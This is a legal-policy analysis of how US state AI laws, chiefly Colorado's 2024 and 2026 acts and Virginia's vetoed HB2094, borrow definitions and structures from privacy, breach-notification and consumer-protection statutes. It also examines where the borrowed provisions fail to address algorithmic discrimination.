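# How AI Laws Copy Privacy, Data Breach and Consumer Protection Statutes, and Where the Copies Fail

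## The older laws that AI bills draw on, and how copying happens

The Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), which the governor vetoed, would have regulated decisions on "access to employment" but protected only "consumers". Its definition of that word, almost identical to the one in the state's privacy act, excluded anyone acting in an employment context.

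Most American AI law comes from the states. Congress has enacted no general statute on AI or consumer privacy, so state legislators have written their own. By the late spring of 2024, MultiState's *Lessons for AI from the Data Privacy Debate* counted 638 AI bills in 45 states for that year, 53 of which had already become law. It also described the people working on those bills as having been through the earlier debates over privacy legislation. They could draw on older statutes, including some they had written themselves.

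Borrowing from those statutes saves work and gives courts and companies terms they already know. It can also fail, because a rule designed for stolen account numbers may do little about software that ranks job applicants unfairly. An AI provision's source statute is the older law it comes from, or appears to come from. An AI law has an inherited error if the borrowed provision defeats or distorts the law's purpose. The source statutes fall into three groups: breach notification laws, comprehensive privacy laws, and laws against unfair and deceptive practices.

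### Breach notification laws

A breach notification law requires an organisation that has exposed personal data to tell the people affected, and often a regulator. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002). Every other state has since passed one, and many used California's act as their model, according to The IT Law Wiki's *California Security Breach Notification Act*.

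A breach notification law sets out what requires a notice, when it is due and who receives it. Under the California Civil Code's *Section 1798.82* (2011), a business must notify a resident after it discovers or hears of a security breach in which an unauthorised person acquired the resident's unencrypted personal information, or in which there is reason to believe so. It must do this "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", with allowance for the needs of the police and for the time it takes to find out how far the breach went. The wording sets no number of days.

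All of this suits the harm the legislature had in mind, identity theft, which FindLaw's *California Raises the Bar on Data Security and Privacy* describes as one of California's fastest growing crimes at the time. A resident who knows that a thief has her account number can close the account. Legislators later extended the disclosure requirement. Under the California Civil Code's *Section 1798.82* (2022), a business must also disclose a breach when the intruder took encrypted data together with the key.

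### Comprehensive privacy laws

A comprehensive privacy law gives a state's residents general rights over the personal data that businesses hold about them. In *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*, a release from a technology trade association, Jones (2026) reports that twenty-three states have such a law. Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont joined in 2026.

California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, in 2018. It began as a ballot initiative, which the sponsors withdrew when the legislature passed a similar bill. Legislators in other states soon introduced bills based on it. *Copycat CCPA Bills Introduced in States Across Country*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, found new privacy bills in nine states in a single month, six of them on the full California model, even though critics were already calling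 some of the act's provisions inoperable. Yet no other state has enacted a law built mainly on California's. Francis (2025), in *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*, suggests that the act kept changing too much to serve as a template, since voters amended it in 2020 and regulators have been adding rules ever since. A footnote gives coordinated lobbying for a rival text as another possible cause.

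That rival text was the Washington Privacy Act, a bill that Washington State legislators introduced in 2019 and in several later years but never enacted. It failed largely because they could not agree on a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue without waiting for the state to act. Virginia enacted a version in 2021, Colorado and Connecticut followed with stronger ones, and by December 2025 eighteen of the nineteen laws in Francis's survey were based on the Washington framework. Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) describes the four newest laws as broadly Virginia-style, although *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that Louisiana added a stand-alone revenue threshold like California's.

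Under the Washington framework, a company's duties depend on its role. The controller decides why and how to process personal data and has most of the duties. The processor handles the data for the controller, under a contract and on the controller's instructions. Both terms come from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The laws exempt small controllers, commonly those that handle the data of fewer than 100,000 residents, or fewer than 25,000 if the company earns a set share of its revenue from selling data. They protect residents only in their private lives, except in California, whose act also covers employees' data.

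A resident can ask to see her data, correct it, take a copy elsewhere or have the controller delete it. She can also opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of her data, and profiling used in decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects". This last phrase is the main link to AI law. Virginia's *Consumer Data Protection Act* defines such decisions as those that grant or deny loans, housing, insurance, education enrolment, criminal justice, employment opportunities, health care or basic necessities. AI bills call much the same list "consequential decisions". In *U.S. State AI Legislation*, Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024) found the "similarly significant effects" wording in almost all proposals of this kind and traced it to the GDPR, noting that the state privacy acts use it too.

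For riskier activities, such as selling personal data, handling sensitive data or some kinds of profiling, the controller must write a data protection assessment. In it, the company itself weighs the benefits of the activity against the risks to the individual that remain after safeguards. Rice and colleagues liken the impact assessments in AI bills to these documents, since both set out a system's purpose, risks, benefits and safeguards.

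Usually only the attorney general can enforce these acts, and in most states the penalties are up to $7,500 per violation. In California, the attorney general shares enforcement with a dedicated privacy agency. Many of the acts also contain a cure period, which requires the attorney general to notify a company before suing and give it time, such as sixty days, to fix the violation. Francis found that this requirement never expires in eight states, including Texas and Virginia. Only California allows private suits, and only in narrow circumstances after data breaches.

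These enforcement terms came out of political bargaining. Privacy Daily's *State Officials and Privacy Lobbyist Debate Private Right of Action* (2025) quotes James Maroney, the state senator who wrote Connecticut's privacy act, as saying of a private right of action, "I could not have passed a bill with that in Connecticut". An AI bill that copies the enforcement section also copies this compromise, even though legislators might vote differently on AI.

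### Unfair and deceptive practices laws

Every state also has a general consumer protection law against misleading or unfair business conduct. Lawyers call these UDAP laws, for "unfair and deceptive acts and practices". They set a broad standard and don't list covered data or require businesses to write assessments. The attorney general usually enforces them, and typically has to show after the fact that a business misled its customers or treated them unfairly.

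AI bills use consumer protection law in two ways. Some require a specific disclosure, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, on the theory that silence would deceive them. Others create different duties and declare any violation an unfair or deceptive practice (UDAP), which lets the attorney general use existing powers and penalties. Privacy acts had already done this. A report from the Washington State Legislature describes Colorado's privacy act as largely following Virginia's, with enforcement under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. The drafter of an AI bill may therefore have taken its UDAP clause directly from consumer protection law or from an earlier privacy act, and the wording alone is often not enough to tell which.

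### How text travels

One way copying happens is through model bills, which companies, advocacy groups or associations draft for legislators to adapt. Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told Axios that he was seeing more companies work with state legislators on what become model bills, and that states often copy one another's bills. The human resources software company Workday, which had its own model bill, called some state lawmakers a "shadow Congress" on AI.

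Civil rights groups also write model bills. Rice and colleagues report that AI proposals commonly use exemptions from the Online Civil Rights Act, a December 2023 model bill from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The definition of algorithmic discrimination in Virginia's AI act excludes a company's testing of its own system for bias, the widening of an applicant pool "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", and private clubs. The model bill lists the same three exemptions in nearly the same words.

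Trade groups already had experience with privacy legislation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, both advocacy groups, say that industry associations co-wrote many of the privacy laws that followed California's to make them more lenient, according to Tech Brew's *Will US AI regulation follow the same path as data privacy?*. Both advocacy groups are parties to the dispute, and their account does not identify who wrote which clause. The laws' leniency is easier to check than their authorship. A state that copies a weak law also copies its weaknesses. In *Oklahoma, Alabama enact weak privacy laws* (2026), EPIC objects that Oklahoma's new act mirrors laws such as Virginia's and notes that it had given failing grades to eight of the nineteen earlier acts.

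Copying can also happen through legislative drafting offices, where lawyers employed by state legislatures turn a member's idea into statutory text and fit it into the existing code. An office that has drafted a privacy act has working definitions on file, and good drafting practice favours using terms consistently. Virginia's AI act would have gone into Title 59.1 of the state code, five chapters after the privacy act. Matching text could easily arise this way without any lobbyist, but that would be hard to prove because drafting files are mostly confidential.

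AI bills vary even when they copy older laws. *Back to the Future, Part II*, a comparison of privacy and AI law by the law firm Constangy, observes that privacy laws settled around the same few principles, while AI bills still differ on which systems they cover.

### Maroney's working group

The best documented route for copying is one multistate group of legislators working on AI. Connecticut passed its privacy act in 2022 after Maroney had spent three years on it, according to Communications Daily's *Several States Preparing Comprehensive AI Bills for 2025* (2024). During that time he began comparing notes with Robert Rodriguez, a Colorado senator working on his own state's privacy act. *What's next for US state-level AI legislation*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), traces the AI group to those conversations. Maroney says in Pluribus News' *Multistate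 AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers* that the group grew out of the states' work on privacy.

The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group began meeting in September 2023 with more than sixty lawmakers. By October 2024 it had over 200 members, and Maroney told Government Technology that Alabama, Indiana and North Dakota were the only states missing. He chaired its bipartisan steering committee, which included Rodriguez, Michelle Maldonado of Virginia and Giovanni Capriglione of Texas, who all sponsored major AI bills in their own states. The other committee members were legislators from Alaska, Florida, Maryland, Minnesota and New York and an official of California's privacy agency.

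Maroney said openly that he used existing laws as templates, explaining that many members had no background in technology and that shared definitions would make compliance easier. In late 2024 some sixty legislators signed an open letter, which IAPP published, declaring that "the basis for AI state policy should be strong consumer data privacy laws". That line most naturally means that a state needs a privacy act as a foundation for its AI rules, not that legislators should build the AI rules from privacy text. The legislators also promised draft model legislation by January 2025, but made clear that no member was bound to endorse it.

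The group's clearest product is Connecticut's Senate Bill 2. Maroney wrote it with the group's help, according to Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024). Like the Washington Privacy Act, the bill influenced law elsewhere without being enacted in its own state. It died in 2024 under a veto threat from the governor, but Pluribus News reports that it became the model for Colorado's AI act. Rice and colleagues trace the phrase "substantial factor", a test of how large a part AI must play in a decision, from the Connecticut bill, where it first appeared, to the Colorado act.

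The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that receives over 90 percent of its funding from the private sector, convened the meetings. It described itself as a neutral facilitator and said that lawmakers set the agenda, outside experts joined the open sessions, and only lawmakers and their staff attended the closed ones (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). Opponents of state AI laws disputed this, and in February 2025 the Forum withdrew, denying that it wanted to import European-style regulation or had played any part in Capriglione's Texas bill. That April, Privacy Daily's *Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills* (2025) described the group as "on pause". By then, US Senator Ted Cruz was investigating whether the Forum had spent federal grant money pushing for AI laws. The Forum had already said that no grant paid for its work with the group.

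Maroney described the Forum's role as "purely" administrative support, which probably understates it. Rice and colleagues, all three Forum staff, wrote in 2024 that the organisation had engaged directly with state policymakers on numerous proposals. Neither Maroney nor Rice and colleagues said that the Forum wrote bill text. Maroney expected a new convenor to take over. Separately, Princeton University opened a venue for state legislators in September 2025. Kshirsagar (2025), in *The State AI Policy Forum*, presents it as a place for learning rather than advocacy.

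### Four tests for a borrowed provision

Because copying happens in so many ways, an AI law can resemble an older statute for several reasons. Four questions help to tell them apart.

Matching wording shows that two texts are related, but not which came first or whether both drew on something older. For example, many AI bills define "artificial intelligence" alike because they all follow the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Similar structure is weaker evidence of a connection than matching wording. An AI impact assessment has similar parts to a privacy assessment, but two drafters could arrive at that design separately.

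A drafter's statement, a legislative report or press coverage from the time can confirm that similar wording was borrowed. Evidence of this kind supports the path from Connecticut's bill to Colorado's act. Virginia's definition of "consumer" needs its own evidence, however close the wording is.

The provisions that AI bills copy were written to address particular harms. Notifying individuals made sense against identity theft because they could act on the notice. An opt-out from profiling makes sense only if a company holds a file on a known person.

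A provision relies on certain features of the harm it was written to address, and an AI harm may not share them. Four of these features matter most, and different kinds of source statute rely on them to different degrees.

| Source statute | Identifiable victim | Personal data | Discrete event | Single responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach notification law | The resident whose data an intruder took | Essential | The breach | The business that owns or licenses the data |
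| Comprehensive privacy law | The person whom the data describes | Essential | Rarely: processing is continuous | The controller, which instructs the processor |
| Unfair and deceptive practices law | The customer | Not needed | A statement or a practice | The business that dealt with the customer |

Some AI harms fit this grid better than others. When a model rejects a woman's loan application, she is identifiable and the model used her personal data. But if the model discriminates, the pattern may show only across thousands of applications, and she can't see it from her own. A model that could help someone build a weapon may have no victim yet and involve no personal data.

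Responsibility is also divided differently. In privacy law, a processor takes instructions from a controller, but the developer of an AI system usually decides its purpose, training data and design before the deployer, the party that uses it, buys it. Rice and colleagues point out that the developer often cannot see how the system behaves once the deployer is using it, and the deployer may not know how the developer trained it.

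## Colorado: an AI act built like a privacy act, then replaced

Colorado was the first state to enact a general law on AI systems that help make important decisions about people. Governor Jared Polis signed *Senate Bill 24-205* on 17 May 2024. Almost exactly two years later, he signed its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both laws belong to the same article of the state code as the Colorado Privacy Act (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 21-190*, 2021). Robert Rodriguez, the senator who exchanged ideas with Connecticut's James Maroney, sponsored all three. That doesn't prove that anyone copied the privacy act into the AI act, because the privacy wording may have come through Connecticut's Senate Bill 2, which *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (Rice, Lamont and Francis, 2024) also identifies as the AI act's model. The AI act does, however,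 cite the privacy act's section on opting out of profiling.

### The privacy act and the 2024 AI act compared

| Subject | Privacy act (2021) | AI act (2024) | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party that deals with the individual | Controller | Deployer | Similar structure |
| Supplier | Processor, which follows the controller's instructions | Developer, which documents its system for deployers | Similar structure |
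| Decisions covered | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | Nearly the same list | Matching wording |
| Written assessment | Data protection assessment | Impact assessment | Similar structure |
| Opting out of profiling | A right against controllers | Notice of that right | Express citation |
| Correcting data | A general right | A right after an adverse decision | Similar structure |
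| Discrimination | Controllers must avoid unlawful discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent it | Partial counterpart |
| Size threshold | Usually data on 100,000 residents | None | No counterpart |

The two acts are most alike in their lists of decisions. The privacy act covers the "provision or denial" of much the same things as Virginia's, from loans and housing to health care. The AI act uses the same phrase and most of the same list, but drops criminal justice and adds legal services. It also covers the cost and terms of what a person receives, so it can apply to a loan approved at a much worse rate.

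Developers and deployers resemble processors and controllers only in structure. A processor must give the controller the information it needs for a data protection assessment, and a developer must do the same for a deployer's impact assessment. Rice and colleagues note that in both cases the supplier has fewer duties, because it neither deals with the public nor controls the final use. But a landlord who buys a screening product doesn't instruct its developer the way a controller instructs a processor, and the developer may withhold trade secrets. The landlord must assess a system someone else designed, which is presumably why the assessment need only cover what is "reasonably known by or available to" the deployer.

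The privacy act had already touched on algorithmic bias. Orrick's *Colorado Enacts Comprehensive Privacy Legislation* (2021) explains that a controller must write an assessment for profiling that carries a reasonably foreseeable risk of "disparate impact", meaning that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others. The AI act's assessment focuses on discrimination, and a deployer must repeat it every year and within ninety days of a substantial modification. The deployer must also describe how it monitors the system in use.

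The AI act's assessment is weaker than the privacy one in two respects. *Assessing the Assessments*, Tobin-Miyaji's 2025 study of assessment requirements for EPIC, reports that Colorado's privacy rules require an explanation of how the benefits outweigh the risks, and the names and signatures of the people who approved the assessment. The AI act requires neither. It also accepts an assessment written for another law if it is "reasonably similar in scope and effect", so a company could reuse its privacy paperwork.

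The AI act's central duty goes further than privacy law. Developers and deployers must use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The law firm ZwillGen says the privacy act also requires controllers to avoid unlawful discrimination, but the AI act's duty of care extends to developers and requires companies to consider risks in advance. A company that complies with the act's other requirements gets a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so the attorney general has to show that it did not use such care.

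The act also applies to any business in the state that deploys a high-risk system, no matter how few people's data it holds. Deployers with fewer than fifty full-time employees don't have to write an assessment, run a risk management programme or publish a statement about their systems, as long as they use the product as intended and don't train it on their own data. At a Connecticut hearing on Senate Bill 2, Maroney defended the same exemption as a response to small firms that buy off-the-shelf products such as hiring tools. Rice and colleagues, who report this, add that a company's size may be a poor indicator of how risky its system is.

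### A tenant-screening score

Suppose a landlord with eighty employees buys a tenant-screening score. The developer's model uses income, credit history and past eviction filings, and the landlord rejects everyone below a cut-off. The landlord accepts 300 of 500 applicants from one ethnic group and 180 of 500 from another. Every applicant's data is accurate. The gap arises because the model penalises eviction filings that a court later dismissed, and the second group has more of them.

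Such scores are common. Tobin-Miyaji cites a survey of more than 400 California landlords, almost two-thirds of whom received screening reports with an algorithmic score or recommendation. These landlords often relied on the score without scrutinising the underlying report.

The gap may be legal, because the AI act covers only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, and the landlord may be able to justify the criterion. But someone has to notice the gap before anyone can dispute its legality.

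Before deciding on an applicant from the second group, the landlord must notify her that it uses a high-risk AI system and describe the system in plain language. If it rejects her, it must give her the principal reasons, the system's part in the decision, and the types and sources of data. She may learn that an old eviction filing counted against her, but not that 64 per cent of her group failed, compared with 40 per cent of the other.

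The right to correct data doesn't help her, because her data contains no mistake. An appeal might, because a human reviewer could decide that a dismissed filing should not matter and let her have the flat. But the reviewer has only her file to consider, and a reviewer who applies the landlord's usual criteria will reject her again.

The landlord must also tell the applicant, "if applicable", about her right under the privacy act to opt out of profiling. That right probably doesn't apply, because a landlord with a thousand applicants a year falls far below the privacy act's size threshold. It is a minor inherited error that the AI act, which has no size threshold, refers her to a right that is subject to one.

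Only the impact assessment deals with groups. In it, the landlord must analyse whether the system poses foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and must list "any metrics" it used to evaluate performance. If the landlord compared groups' pass rates, the assessment will show the gap. But the act doesn't require that comparison or any other particular test, and a landlord that never recorded its applicants' ethnicity could only estimate the rates. Rice and colleagues see an advantage in this flexibility, because critics had faulted New York City's law on hiring algorithms for prescribing poor metrics. They also report civil society groups' objection that companies get too much leeway to declare their own systems fair.

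The applicant has no right to read the landlord's assessment. The attorney general can demand it, but it is exempt from the state's open records law. She might see more if her landlord had thirty employees, because a small deployer that relies on the exemption must make available to consumers any comparable assessment the developer has supplied. But that document would describe the developer's own tests and might have little to do with this landlord's applicants.

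### The evidence on self-written assessments

There is little evidence on whether companies write honest assessments, though privacy law should have provided some. Tobin-Miyaji's study is a legal and policy analysis from EPIC, an advocacy group that spent two years taking part in California's rulemaking on risk assessments. It compares the requirements of various jurisdictions with EPIC's own framework. This comparison can show what the laws omit, but not how often an assessment has led a company to fix or abandon a harmful system.

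At least seventeen states required some form of risk assessment. Fifteen had largely the same requirement because their privacy acts share a framework, and the study calls that requirement "extremely minimal". Colorado and California had stronger rules. EPIC recommends that companies submit every assessment to a regulator, publish at least a summary, consult the people affected and use independent assessors, none of which Colorado's 2024 act required.

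One drawback of publishing the full assessment, according to the study, is that a company may leave out risks that embarrass it. EPIC therefore accepts a detailed public summary instead.

The study's most concrete example is HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. In 2021 HireVue announced that an audit had found its software free of bias. The audit covered only one narrow use, not the more controversial ones such as facial analysis, and HireVue restricted access to the report. HireVue commissioned the audit voluntarily, so it isn't evidence about legally required assessments, but it does show how much an audit's conclusion depends on who chooses the scope.

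Confidentiality probably explains part of the gap in the evidence. As long as assessments go only to an attorney general who asks for them, researchers can't compare them with what the systems later did.

### From signature to replacement

The 2024 act passed in four weeks, from its introduction on 10 April to its final passage on 8 May, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The final act dropped three provisions from the introduced version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024): documentation duties for general-purpose AI models, a requirement that developers make synthetic content detectable, and a sixty-day cure period for companies during the first year.

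Legislators also changed the definition of algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024) would have covered a system that "materially increases the risk" of unlawful treatment or impact. The enacted text requires that use of the system "result" in such treatment or impact. The duty of care still extends to foreseeable risks, which limits the effect of the change.

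Polis signed the act but urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, the National Law Review reported. He worried about its effect on the state's innovation economy and asked the legislature to focus on intentional discrimination. That focus would have excluded the landlord in the example, who doesn't intend to discriminate. According to Rice and colleagues, federal regulators, data scientists and civil rights advocates had argued that a law against biased AI has to cover disparate impact.

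The legislature later postponed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The AI developer x.AI challenged the act in federal court, and the court halted enforcement on 27 April 2026. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, calls this a temporary restraining order. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) adds that x.AI and the attorney general had asked for the order together, and that x.AI had not yet filed its full motion for a preliminary injunction. The order is therefore poor evidence that the act was unconstitutional.

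Senate Bill 26-189 followed on 1 May and passed both chambers by 9 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Besides the lawsuit, Davis Wright Tremaine credits the bill to long industry opposition and to a working group that Polis had formed soon after signing the first act.

The court order also covers the replacement act. It bars the attorney general from pursuing any violation that occurs before the court rules on x.AI's motion for a preliminary injunction, or within fourteen days after the ruling. x.AI had until 11 June 2026 to file that motion and had signalled that it would. The attorney general may therefore have to wait for the ruling before enforcing the new act, even after 1 January 2027.

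The repeal of the 2024 act also does not take effect until 1 January, so the old duties appear to have been formally in force from 30 June. Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce them over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler (2026).

### What the replacement keeps, drops and borrows

The replacement drops the duty of care, the impact assessment, the risk management programme and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. It keeps notice, explanation, correction and human review. A deployer can give the first notice through a prominent public posting. After an adverse outcome, the deployer has thirty days to describe the decision and the technology's role in it.

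The new act defines human review more clearly than the old one did. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence, and not simply default to the system's output. A deployer must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The rejected tenant may get a more careful second look at her own case, but her landlord no longer has to assess whether the score disadvantages a group. The landlord must keep records for three years, but only those needed to demonstrate compliance with the new act, so they need not address group disadvantage.

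Existing anti-discrimination law still applies. The new act confirms that developers and deployers can both be liable under that law and divides responsibility according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the product in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. The act also voids contract clauses that would make one party pay for the other's discrimination, so Holland & Knight (2026) recommends reviewing contracts with AI vendors immediately.

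These liability rules suit AI better than the division between controller and processor because they account for the consequential choices a supplier makes itself. But they help only claimants who can prove discrimination, and the 2024 act's assessment was one possible source of that proof.

In other ways the replacement is closer to privacy law than the original was. It adopts the privacy act's definitions of "consumer" and "personal data" by citing them, and it requires correction procedures "consistent with" the privacy act's section on individual rights. The drafters evidently saw that some of the privacy act's limits would cause problems. Its definition of "consumer" excludes employees and job applicants, so they added both back. They also provided that the privacy act's exceptions for employment records, utility customers' data and data held by public bodies do not apply to the right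 of correction.

They left the exception for credit reporting in place. The exception covers information about a person's creditworthiness, character or reputation when a reporting agency, or a business that uses its reports, handles that information under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. Many tenant-screening reports are likely to qualify. If a court reads the exception into the new act, an applicant with a false entry in her report would have no right to a correction under that act and would have to rely on the federal law.

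Even without that exception, the new right would help the tenant in the example no more than the old one would. The harm comes from her score, and under the act a deployer need not correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations".

The sixty-day cure period that legislators removed in 2024 also returned, and lasts until 2030. The attorney general must adopt rules on notices after adverse outcomes, correction and human review by 1 January 2027, when companies' duties begin, so companies may have little time to adapt to the rules. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the act in the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

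### The personal-data condition

The 2024 act regulated "artificial intelligence systems". Its replacement regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which it defines as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate output for decisions about an individual. The duties apply only when that output materially influences a consequential decision.

The term appears to come from California, whose privacy agency was already drafting rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" when Colorado passed its first act. Rice and colleagues found that the 2024 act's list of excluded tools, such as calculators, firewalls and spell-checkers, contained everything that California's draft excluded and more. The 2026 act keeps most of this list and adds California's name for the technology. The texts are strongly similar, but no drafter's statement confirms that Colorado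 copied California.

A privacy agency has good reason to regulate only the use of personal data, because its powers come from a privacy act. California's draft rules therefore required a notice before a business used such technology to process a consumer's personal information. The Colorado legislature was not limited to personal data.

Most software used to make decisions about individuals meets the condition, because it can hardly rank an applicant without using data about her. The landlord's score, which draws on income and credit history, plainly meets it. But the privacy act's definition of personal data leaves out information lawfully available from government records. A product that ranked people only on public court filings could arguably fall outside the AI act altogether, though few products are likely to be so limited. A more likely problem is that a deployer would refuse to correct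 a false eviction record by arguing that a court record is public information and so not "personal data".

The condition also leaves out software that uses only data about places or markets. A landlord might use a model of local rents to set a minimum income for an entire building. The model would affect who could live there without processing any applicant's data. The 2024 definition covered any machine-based system that infers outputs from its inputs, so it could have covered this model, although the landlord might have argued that a rule for the whole building was not a decision about a consumer.

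### Exemptions for sectors under federal privacy law

State privacy acts commonly exempt data that federal privacy law already protects. Colorado's exempts certain health, credit, education and financial data so that companies do not have to follow two sets of rules on the same subject. In an AI law, such an exemption makes sense only if the other statute covers unfair decisions as well as data handling.

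The 2024 act included several protections for these sectors, with conditions, although Holland & Knight describes such protections as "absent or underdeveloped" in that act. A bank, for instance, was exempt only if its regulator's guidance was at least as strict as the act and required regular audits for compliance with anti-discrimination law. The act also exempted insurers covered by Colorado's statute on insurance algorithms.

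The replacement keeps the insurance exemption, which makes sense because the insurance statute prohibits unfair discrimination by algorithms and predictive models. The new accommodation for lenders is also sound. A lender may rely on the notice it already sends under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which also prohibits discrimination, if the notice includes what Colorado requires.

The exemption for health care is harder to justify. It covers organisations subject to the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), whose privacy rules protect patients' information. A Colorado hospital subject to HIPAA is exempt from almost all of the new act, except for decisions about employment and some about financial assistance. It need only give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies. Tobin-Miyaji cites a 2020 study of an algorithm that unfairly prevented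 Black patients from receiving kidney transplants. A hospital could use such an algorithm while keeping every patient's records confidential.

The exemption is also broader than its counterpart in the privacy act, which excludes health information rather than the organisation that holds it. If the drafters took the idea from privacy law, they copied an error and made it larger. Hospitals are still liable under anti-discrimination law, because the exemption doesn't extend to the section on liability.

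A school covered by the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, which governs student records, can use its existing procedures for inspecting and amending those records instead of creating new ones. A parent can use them to get a wrong grade corrected. They are less suited to challenging a ranking that uses correct grades but treats a group unfairly, although the school must still offer reconsideration "where applicable".

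Colorado's privacy act continues to apply alongside the new law. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that, under the privacy rules, a controller that profiles people for decisions on matters such as loans or housing must disclose whether anyone has evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias. The new act doesn't explain how the two sets of duties fit together. The privacy act also requires an assessment for profiling with a foreseeable risk of disparate impact. Once the AI act's impact assessment disappears, this will be the state's main general requirement to examine automated decisions for effects on groups. It applies only to controllers above the size threshold, so it doesn't cover the landlord with a thousand applicants.

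## Virginia: a definition of "consumer" that leaves out workers

Virginia's House Bill 2094 of 2025 dealt with algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and several other matters. Its definition of "consumer" was almost the same as the one in Colorado's privacy act, which leaves out employees and job applicants. Colorado's legislators added both groups back when they reused that definition in 2026. Virginia's bill had no such addition, and lawyers who read it disagreed about whether it protected employees or job applicants.

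### One definition in two laws

Virginia's privacy act defines a consumer as a resident "acting only in an individual or household context" and excludes anyone "acting in a commercial or employment context". The Virginia General Assembly copied this definition almost word for word into House Bill 2094.

The bill also cites the privacy act in its clause on correcting data, so its drafters plainly knew that act. Waller and Austin (2025), who practise law in Virginia, identified the definition as the privacy act's language in *Virginia AI Bills Could Serve As Nationwide Model*. No drafter has confirmed the borrowing, although any other explanation is hard to believe.

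The exclusion makes sense in a privacy law. Without it, an employee could use a right to deletion to ask her employer to erase a disciplinary record, and every supplier with a purchasing manager's name and work number on file would owe that manager the full set of rights. The exclusion is still a policy choice, since California's act covers employees' data.

That defence does not apply to House Bill 2094, because the bill gave no one a right to delete a file. It covered a list of decisions that companies make about people, including hiring.

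The privacy act already contained this contradiction before the AI bill, because its list of significant decisions includes "employment opportunities" even though its definition of "consumer" excludes people acting in an employment context. The contradiction mattered less there because the list mainly limits one right, the opt-out from profiling, whereas in House Bill 2094 the scope of almost every duty depended on the list.

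### A job applicant

Suppose a logistics company in Richmond uses software to score applicants for warehouse jobs. The software combines each application with a work history bought from a data broker, and rejects low scorers before anyone reads their applications.

If a rejected applicant counts as a consumer, the company has much the same duties as under Colorado's 2024 act, including reasonable care and an impact assessment. It must also tell her which personal attributes the system measures, how it measures them and why they matter to the decision, according to the bill's full text in AGORA's *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)* (2025). This notice is due by the time the company uses the system "to interact with a consumer", so the company might argue that software used only internally never triggers it.

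After rejecting the applicant, the company must give her reasons, a chance to correct her data, and an appeal, but only because the score used data she had not supplied herself. If the software had scored only her application form, she would get no reasons or appeal. The right of correction also applies "pursuant to" the privacy act, whose definition of "consumer" has the same exclusion, so the company could argue again that she is not a consumer.

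If she is not a consumer, she loses the bill's other protections as well as these individual rights. The bill regulated only systems intended to make consequential decisions or to be a substantial factor in them, and it defined a consequential decision by its effect on a consumer. A tool used only for hiring would therefore make no consequential decisions and would not count as high-risk. It would need no impact assessment, and its developer would owe the company using it no documentation.

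Ogletree, a law firm that advises employers, concluded that applicants were "ostensibly" covered. It reasoned that a job seeker acts for herself and not on behalf of a business, so she is still a private individual when she applies. WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor’s Signature in Virginia* instead said the definition created "a carve-out for employers using AI". The post did not explain how far the carve-out went, and it listed access to employment among the decisions covered.

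On job applicants, Ogletree's reading is the better one. If nobody seeking a job can be a consumer, the words "access to employment" apply to almost no one, and courts try not to read statutes that way. The bill also required courts to construe consumers' protections broadly and exemptions narrowly. It exempted systems acquired by the federal government, except those used in decisions "concerning employment or housing", and that exception would be odd in a bill that did not cover employment at all.

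An employer could respond by pointing to the privacy act, where the legislature had already put an employment item alongside the same exclusion. A phrase that fits poorly with a copied definition may be left over from the earlier law rather than a sign of what legislators intended.

The applicant could not have asked a court to settle the question, because only the attorney general could enforce the bill. The penalty for a violation that was not wilful was at most $1,000, plus legal costs. A company could have relied on the carve-out reading at fairly low risk until the attorney general challenged it.

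### An employee facing dismissal

Suppose the same company tracks the output of its warehouse staff, and its software automatically fires anyone whose score stays low for a month. One worker has a disability that slows her down on some tasks.

Both readings lead to the same result here. Ogletree thought that an employee dealing with her employer's monitoring software would generally be acting in an employment context and "might no longer be considered" a consumer. Waller and Austin wrote that the definition "removes employees from the mix". The company would then owe her no notice or appeal, and would not have to assess whether the software penalises disabled workers.

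Even if the legislature had deleted the exclusion, a court might have held that her dismissal was not a consequential decision. The bill covered the provision or denial of "access to employment", which describes getting a job better than losing one.

She could still sue under existing disability discrimination law, because the bill expressly preserved other legal claims, but she would have no assessment to draw on.

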